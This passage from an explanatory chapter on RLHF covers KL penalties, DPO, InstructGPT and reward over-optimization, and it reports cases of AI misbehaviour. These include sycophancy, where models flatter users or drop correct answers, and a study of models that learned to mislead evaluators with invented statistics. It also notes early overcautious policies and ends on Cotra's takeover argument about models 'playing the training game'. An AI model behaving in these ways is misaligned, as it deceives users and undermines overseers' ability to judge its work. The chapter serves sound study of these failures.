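where E stands for the average over prompts and the policy's answers, and β is the weight of the penalty. KL, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. In practice, the algorithm subtracts β times this logarithm from the reward of each answer. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 2.3β.

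The reward and the penalty prevent different failures. Without the reward, the best policy would be the starting model, including all the faults it learned from its examples. The penalty is needed because a policy trained only on the reward can abandon ordinary language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. In one test, the reward came from a classifier that distinguished positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Without the penalty, the model continued a sentence about a woman's love for a man with strings of words such as "easily easily easily". The classifier had learned to recognise praise in real reviews but had not been trained to give nonsense a low score.

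Stiennon and colleagues describe two purposes of the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring different answers instead of collapsing to one, and it keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

A programming mistake showed that the penalty can keep a model's English natural without keeping its content acceptable. Ziegler and colleagues changed their code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model was trained to write natural English that would get the worst possible rating. Contract labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when given an innocent opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest giving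 labelers a way to stop training, as Toyota workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

Developers disagree about how strong the penalty should be. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe an assistant that Anthropic trained with a β of 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the deduction stayed below 0.1. A deduction of 0.1 would move a predicted preference from 50% to about 52%. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary at that strength.

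### The best policy under the penalty

For any reward and any β, the policy that maximises the objective has a simple formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula gives the best policy because the objective for a given prompt equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

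Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the numerators are 0.5 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.2 × 7.39, or 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The same calculation for other values of β gives this:

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from the start |
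|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.70 | 0 |
| β = 4 | 41% | 32% | 27% | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| β = 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 97.2% | 1.97 | 1.47 |

As with the blunt and gentle answers, a weak penalty gives almost all the probability to the answer with the highest reward. B's probability falls almost to zero at β = 0.25, although its reward is above the starting average. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero for every β, however high its reward.

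Each further gain in reward also requires more divergence than the last. In all three rows, the gain over the starting model is roughly 1.1 times the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence. Bai and colleagues found nearly the same straight-line relation between reward and the square root of the divergence during much of their training of real models. They argue that, near the starting point, the reward changes in proportion to the change in the policy, while the divergence grows with its square. They speculate that training in this region mostly concentrates the model on behaviour it already had, and that new skills would show up as a departure from the line.

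Nobody can apply the formula directly to a language model because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, so PPO approaches the optimum step by step. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum for a small version of GPT-2 and the automatic sentiment reward by drawing many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, the model trained with PPO still had a significantly lower reward than the optimum at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

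### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the best policy also works in reverse. If one knows the policy, one can calculate the reward for which it would be the best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels:

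r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log[π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log[π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)]

The row for β = 1 in the table confirms this. For C the logarithm is log(0.53/0.2), or 0.97, and for A it is log(0.18/0.5), or −1.03 when calculated from the unrounded probability. The difference is 2, the same as the difference between their rewards.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses this to skip the reward model. It puts the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the language model itself to predict people's choices. If y_w is the answer a person chose and y_l the one they rejected, the loss is

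−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). At the start the policy equals the reference model, both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance of the person's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer while halving that of the rejected one. The predicted chance rises to 53% and the loss falls to 0.63. The penalty for drifting away has no term of its own here. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, it acts through the reference model inside the loss.

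DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, much like supervised fine-tuning. It needs no separate reward model or value function, and the model generates no answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, reports results similar to or better than those of RLHF with PPO, with almost no hyperparameter tuning. The paper leaves open how well a model trained this way performs on prompts unlike those in its training data.

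The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy is the best one for some reward, but training searches through all policies, including many that are not. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. The starting model produces A and B half the time each and never produces C. In the only comparison in the data, A beat B. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever B's probability is zero and A's is not. A policy that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody has judged C. RLHF cannot arrive at this policy, because the formula for its best policy multiplies C's starting probability, which is zero, so C's probability stays at zero.

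Zeng and colleagues also compared PPO and DPO on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the PPO model's answers 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, with ties in the other 28%. The comparison used only one dataset and an automatic judge, so it is not conclusive. PPO probably did better because its policy gets scores for its own current answers, while a DPO policy learns only from answers collected beforehand. Developers can reduce the difference by collecting new comparisons between the DPO model's answers as it changes, but this makes the method more complicated.

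### From happy endings to summaries

Ziegler and colleagues were among the first to train a large pretrained language model with a reward learned from human feedback. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in a network. Contractors chose the best of four continuations of a passage, and about 5,000 choices were enough to train the model to write positively or with vivid description. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% to 88% of the time.

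Summaries went less well, even with 60,000 choices. The model copied whole sentences from the source in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The contractors still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and the instructions asked contractors to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some contractors checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. They warned that when the same pool of people trains and grades a model, good grades show only that it has learned to please them.

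Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tried to improve the contractors' judgments. They trained each contractor, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored the results. Contractors came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. The researchers also switched from collecting judgments continuously during training to collecting them in large batches, and retrained the models between batches. The final dataset had about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

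The main early evidence for RLHF on text came from an experiment in summarizing posts. Judges compared each model's summaries with those written by the people who had posted. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, but preferred those from a model ten times as large only 43% of the time after supervised fine-tuning alone. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback did better still. Part of the gain came from length, since the feedback models wrote longer summaries that covered more of the post. Correcting for length lowered the preference for these models by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

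The larger model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although its feedback training used only Reddit posts. The reward model had apparently learned something about summaries in general. But it was still imperfect, and Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising too hard against it made the summaries worse.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended training on human feedback from one task to anything that customers asked for. Most prompts came from people trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website, and nearly half asked for new text, such as a story in which a bear makes friends with a seal. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers, ranked the models' answers and judged the results. The researchers used a screening test to choose the contractors, partly for their ability to recognise harmful text.

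The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Some of this advantage arose because GPT-3 often continued a prompt instead of answering it. When the researchers added examples to GPT-3's prompt to show it what to do, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Most test prompts came from customers who were using earlier InstructGPT models, which could have favoured the new ones, but results on prompts written for GPT-3 were similar.

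These judgments share a weakness with those of Ziegler and colleagues, since the contractors who graded the models had also supplied the training data for the reward. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. InstructGPT also invented facts less often, which is more independent evidence of improvement. In tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising a text, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of answers and InstructGPT in 21%.

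The gains were smaller in other respects. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that request, the two were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote much more of it. Training had made the model better at following instructions, good or bad. This matched the contractors' task during training, which was to put helpfulness first. In the final tests, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead. InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, which compare the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences with different stereotypes.

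The model also made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer was that there were many theories, some of them held by experts. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few questions with false premises. They attribute the model's hedging on easy questions to having told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

Training on customers' prompts made the model worse at some standard tests, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, and translation from French to English. Researchers call such a loss an *alignment tax*. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't fully repair the loss and greatly lowered the reward. A third term in the objective, which raised the probability of ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data, worked better. With it, the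 model lost less on all the tests and passed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it remained behind on DROP, translation and a version of SQuAD. The contractors liked its answers about as much as before.

These steps took little computing power compared with training GPT-3, which had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second). Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model used 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning stage used 60, together less than 2% of that amount. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cautions that these two figures do not cover all the resources used in training after the base model. Even so, human feedback improved the model for users more than making it a hundred times larger did.

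The reward was based on the judgments of a narrow group of people. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions and settled doubtful cases. The prompts came from customers OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The second group of contractors came through the same hiring companies, so their agreement with the first group shows only that the results extend to similar people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

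### Fresh comparisons every week

InstructGPT's reward model learned mostly from answers written before reinforcement learning began, so the policy could develop behavior unlike anything people had judged, as the Pong player of 2017 did. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic dealt with this by repeating the process. For about five weeks, they had crowdworkers compare answers from their newest models, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies roughly once a week. The largest models had 52 billion parameters.

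Crowdworkers talked with the models and chose between two replies at each turn. They clearly preferred the models from the weekly process, but those models had also benefited from about 20% more data and better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only comparisons from the earliest model, while the other took a third from that model, a third from a model that wrote many answers and showed the ones with the highest scores, and a third from the weekly models. With everything else equal, crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the improvement came partly from which replies people compared.

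The new comparisons were also harder to learn from, because two good answers differ less obviously than a good one and a bad one. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between answers from the earliest model but only 67% of choices between answers from the weekly models.

Bai and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers and started from a model trained to behave as if its prompt always contained examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The success of this approach suggests that the first stage can vary as long as the policy starts out giving reasonable answers. They also found that the alignment tax depends on model size. Training on feedback lowered their small models' scores on standard tests, but raised the scores of their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on most of those tests.

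Teaching the model to avoid harm proved harder than teaching it to help. For helpfulness, crowdworkers chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the *more* harmful reply, to explore how badly it might behave. Training then treated the other reply as the better one. The data therefore showed the model what to avoid but contained few examples of a very good response to a harmful request, and a flat refusal was enough for a high score. Some early policies became too cautious and recommended professional help to anyone who expressed even slight unhappiness. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues wanted future crowdworkers to choose the best response instead, so that a model could learn to explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the person out of it, as a hostage negotiator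 would.

### Preference training in recent recipes

Developers have since added more stages and far more data, so training on preferences is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes two recipes that many later models have followed. One is Tülu 3, which was openly documented in 2024, and the other is that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. Both add training on verifiable rewards, which come from automatically checking the answer.

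| | Example answers | Preferences | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 13,000 prompts | Rankings for 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 | None |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | About 1 million | About 1 million pairs | About 10,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Over 100,000 at the start, about 800,000 later | Reward models for general preferences in the last stage | Large-scale training on reasoning problems, and again in the last stage |

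In Tülu 3, preference training came midway through training and made the model much better at conversation, while also improving its other skills. In DeepSeek-R1, it came at the end, to refine a model that had gained its main abilities from problems with checkable answers.

DPO has become a common way to carry out the preference stage. *WildTrace* describes the typical 2026 recipe as combining supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, with DPO usually following the fine-tuning. OLMo 3 Instruct, a 2025 model with published training data, has such a DPO stage. *GAW-PO* (2026), which tests a variation of DPO on this model, used about 209,000 of its preference pairs and reports that these are 80% of the total, so the full set has about 260,000 pairs. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to roughly one-eighth as many prompts, but each prompt could produce many pairs, since a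 ranking of nine answers contains 36.

Several recipes published in 2026 divide the training among specialist models. The developers first fine-tune one model on a broad set of examples, then train separate copies of it as specialists in different fields, with further fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning. Finally, they train a single student model to reproduce what the specialists do, using answers the student itself writes. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was the first model with a published account of this method. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Other developers arrange the stages differently. GLM-5, for example, goes through three rounds of reinforcement learning before the specialists' skills are combined in one model.

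Lambert writes that ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not released full details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of that training still depends on people comparing the model's responses.

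## Where the learned reward goes wrong

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan and asks whether it is any good. RLHF can lead to a bad reply in three ways. The reward model may predict the raters' preferences poorly and give bad advice a high score because it is long and neatly laid out. The raters may have preferred praise to criticism, in which case even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward flattery. Or training may have produced a chatbot that pursues approval for its own sake and gives honest advice only when that scores well. These faults need different remedies. For example, collecting more comparisons from the same raters makes the reward model match their judgments more closely, including their mistakes.

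### An imperfect copy of people's choices

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a policy can safely be optimised against a reward model. They trained several summarising policies against an early version of their reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and asked contractors to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the contractors' opinion of the summaries fell increasingly below the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher-scoring summaries were worse.

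Their reward models were accurate on ordinary summaries. When contractors made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. This bias against shorter summaries does little damage as long as the reward model only scores summaries that haven't been optimized for its score. But training a policy to raise the score steers it towards the summaries that gain most from the bias.

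This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For a learned reward, the effect is called *over-optimization*, or raising the reward model's score so far that the answers get worse by the standard the score is meant to measure.

Measuring over-optimisation precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead of people. They treated this model as the "gold" standard of quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

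They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, *best-of-n sampling*, leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

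reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, unrelated to the step size and penalty weight represented by the same letters in earlier formulas. α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how fast over-optimization reduces the gain.

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is d − 0.2d². It peaks at d = 2.5, where its slope, 1 − 0.4d, is zero.

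| Distance d | KL divergence | Answers drawn per prompt | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

At d = 5 the whole improvement is gone, while the proxy score has kept rising roughly in proportion to d. Reaching that distance by sampling would take 200 billion answers, which nobody draws in practice, but reinforcement learning can move far from its starting point in an ordinary training run. In the formula for reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. Distances are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same gain.

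Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Larger policies gained less from the training than smaller ones but did not over-optimize more.

Random error in the proxy accounts for part of the shortfall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise that varies just as much, and both follow a bell curve. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better in true quality, and the other point is noise. Such noise makes the gain in quality smaller than the gain in score, but it never makes quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.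 For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Reward models still make many mistakes on ordinary answers too. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared recent reward models on three collections of answer pairs. Models that output a single number, as InstructGPT's did, picked the better answer 73% to 80% of the time on average. The best model, which reconsidered its first verdict in writing before giving a final one, averaged 82.9% but scored only 72% on one collection. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is also a poor guide to how reliable a reward model will be once a policy is training against it.

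### Penalties, ensembles and fresh feedback

The KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimization, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, an effect "akin to early stopping". They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

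*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) qualifies this finding. It proves that when training reaches the best policy under the penalty, the harm from errors in the reward model grows exponentially with the size of the errors and with the inverse of the penalty weight. The formula for the best policy shows why. If the reward model scores one answer 2 points too high, the error multiplies that answer's odds by exp(2/w), where w is the penalty weight. This is a factor of about 7 at a weight of 1 and about 3,000 at a weight of 0.25. A developer who can track true quality may do just as well by stopping training before it falls, but one who sees only the reward model's score has good reason to keep the penalty strong.

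Another protection is to average the scores of several reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did with their backflipping robot. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that if the models' errors cancel out on average, the trained policy approaches the one that the true reward would have produced as the number of reward models grows. They cite experiments by Coste and colleagues in which such ensembles reduced over-optimization, but also Eisenstein and colleagues' observation that the problem persists when the models share the same errors. For example, five reward models trained on the same contractors' choices may all give higher scores to long summaries, in which case their average will have the same bias.

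Fresh comparisons, such as those Anthropic collected for its weekly retraining, cover the answers the policy currently produces. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. If developers split training into k equal stages, each with a new reward model, the final gold score rises by βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single stage peaks at a distance of 4.5 with a gold score of 1.8, while four stages over the same distance would reach 4.3. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, which is doubtful, since Bai and colleagues found the newer comparisons harder to predict. In this calculation, retraining also doesn't reduce the losses from random error.

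Fresh feedback becomes expensive when only experts can judge the answers. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to get more out of each expert judgement by using written comments as well as scores. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories. A second copy of it served as the reward model, and a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for the human expert. They measured success as a share of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's own scores:

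- Training against the small grader without any expert help achieved 8% of the improvement before the stories began to get worse.
- Giving the grader a *rubric*, a list of grading criteria based on the expert's comments, achieved up to 35% with about one-fiftieth of the expert judgements.
- Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's full comments achieved about 80% with up to twenty times fewer judgements than direct training, and all of it with three times fewer.

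A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores failed much sooner. Over-optimization began within 200 training steps of every update, even when this grader had as much data as the most successful version. It apparently learned surface features from the scores, while graders trained on the comments learned reasons that still applied when the stories changed. In a second task, writing plans for safety experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5, fine-tuning on comments again produced the full improvement, but rubrics did no better than a plain instruction to grade the plans.

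Ye and Benton also found that timing mattered, because over-optimization was difficult to reverse. But they ran each method only once or twice, and the model acting as the expert is probably more consistent than a group of human experts would be.

### Raters who reward flattery

Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out errors in human judgement, because their gold model is right by definition. Real raters can all choose the worse answer. The best-studied result of such errors is *sycophancy*, in which a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong.

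*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more favourable feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it, and less favourable when they claimed to dislike it. Asked which country produced the most rice in 2020, GPT-4 correctly named China, then apologised and switched to India after the user expressed doubt. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged. Even a user's hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%.

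To test whether raters encourage this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons that crowdworkers had made for Anthropic's assistant. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used the results to predict which reply the crowdworkers chose. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win, and no single feature changed its chances by more than about six percentage points. The raters' preference for agreement was therefore modest, but training can amplify it.

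The bonus for agreeing with the user matters most when the rater cannot easily tell who is right. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared replies that corrected the user with persuasive replies that agreed. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe, since each agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so it shows that a persuasive enough agreeing reply can beat a correction but does not measure how often ordinary replies do.

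Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and some forms of sycophancy increased during that stage, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause. In a separate test, choosing the answer that the same reward model scored highest, out of up to 32, reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy that the researchers measured.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families, from base models through fine-tuning and preference training to the released products. Base models rarely dropped a correct answer because a user objected, but every version with later training did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. This confirms that sycophancy comes from training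 after the base model, but that training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so raters' preferences may not be the only cause.

These studies count changed answers and shifts in tone. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that research on sycophancy does not measure how people perceive the replies, although flattery depends on how it comes across. The objection is strongest for feedback on poems, where a gentler tone may just be polite, and weaker for factual errors, such as naming the wrong country.

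### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

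For example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest reply's combined reward is 0.7 higher. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply's is 0.2 higher. The policy then learns to flatter, even though both signals still give the same scores.

OpenAI's checks before the release relied largely on the same kind of approval. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first explanation, reproduced on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that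 it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The feedback is short-term because users rate a reply right after reading it, long before they find out whether the advice was good.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good. In a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

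### More convincing, but no more correct

Flattery is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for errors that people fail to notice. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, a general one trained on public votes between chatbots and one trained on judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, which imitated the quick checks people made in a pilot study. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program.

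After training, people approved of the models' work more often, although it was hardly more correct:

| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work that people accepted, before and after | All mistaken judgements, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
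| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The evaluators were as careful as before, using all their time on the questions and writing slightly more tests for the programs. But the trained model supported wrong answers with consistent arguments and invented statistics, whereas the original model had sometimes argued for one option and then defended the other. The trained model's programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

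There are serious doubts about how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models didn't see the passages at all, so they couldn't check the answers. Since the policy also lacked the text it needed to answer correctly, training could improve little except persuasiveness. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

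Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas training in the original set-up left it at about 50%, and the policy no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments. Their result casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on the mechanism. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. The original experiment is best read as showing what RLHF does when the reward cannot distinguish true from false. Developers can avoid this for questions about a passage by supplying the passage, but this is harder when the answer is a long report that no rater has time to check.

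### Written principles and rubrics

If raters reward the wrong things, a developer can write down what to reward instead and have a language model judge answers against it. In *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model follows a list of human-written principles to produce example answers and comparisons. Anthropic used AI judgements of harmlessness to train Claude 2's reward model, but kept human judgements for helpfulness. With this method, the reward depends on who writes the principles and how the judging model interprets them.

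A model that ranks answers according to a written constitution can misread it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into a rubric of 329 items, each describing one behaviour that a model can score separately, such as overstating certainty. They used 89 of them in their experiments. Three smaller models, one each from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, scored answers on these items and also ranked the answers according to the constitution. The researchers then calculated how much weight each item must have had in the rankings.

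The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but sycophancy had a positive weight in the rankings by Google's Gemma 3 12B. The weight was near zero for Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. An ordinary reward model trained on Gemma's rankings would probably have passed the preference on without anyone noticing. With a rubric, the developer can see the weight and change it.

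Gaebler and colleagues did so, then fine-tuned each model on the answers that scored highest under the corrected reward. To test the models, they asked each one to rate the same text twice, once for a user who liked it and once for a user who disliked it. A heavier penalty on sycophancy greatly reduced the gap between the two ratings, even for arguments, a type of text the models had not seen in this training. Some of the gap remained, partly because the graders made mistakes.

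A rubric can also keep out biases that none of its items describe. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered comparisons to favour stereotyped job recommendations for men and women. Policies trained with standard reward models learned the bias and extended it to film recommendations, while policies trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric has an item for whether a response treats people differently by gender, but no item for which gender benefits, so the reward could hardly learn to favour the stereotype.

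These experiments only selected among existing answers, which puts much less pressure on the reward than reinforcement learning does. Under stronger pressure, a policy could exploit grading errors or any behaviour the 329 items don't cover, so rubrics can still be over-optimized. Rubrics also leave open what the weights should be. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the models became both more helpful and more harmful.

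### A model that pursues approval

So far the faults have been in the reward. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues that training on human approval could also produce a capable model with dangerous aims. Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* builds the case from these premises:

1. Companies race to build the most powerful AI they can, and training large models with human feedback on many different tasks is enough to produce systems that can automate scientific research.
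2. The companies' safety work consists mainly of rewarding behaviour that looks good and penalising bad behaviour that they notice.
3. A model this capable understands its own situation, including the fact that people are training it and how those people judge its work.
4. Human judgements contain systematic mistakes, so a model that does whatever earns the highest score will outscore one that is always honest. Training therefore favours what Cotra calls "playing the training game".
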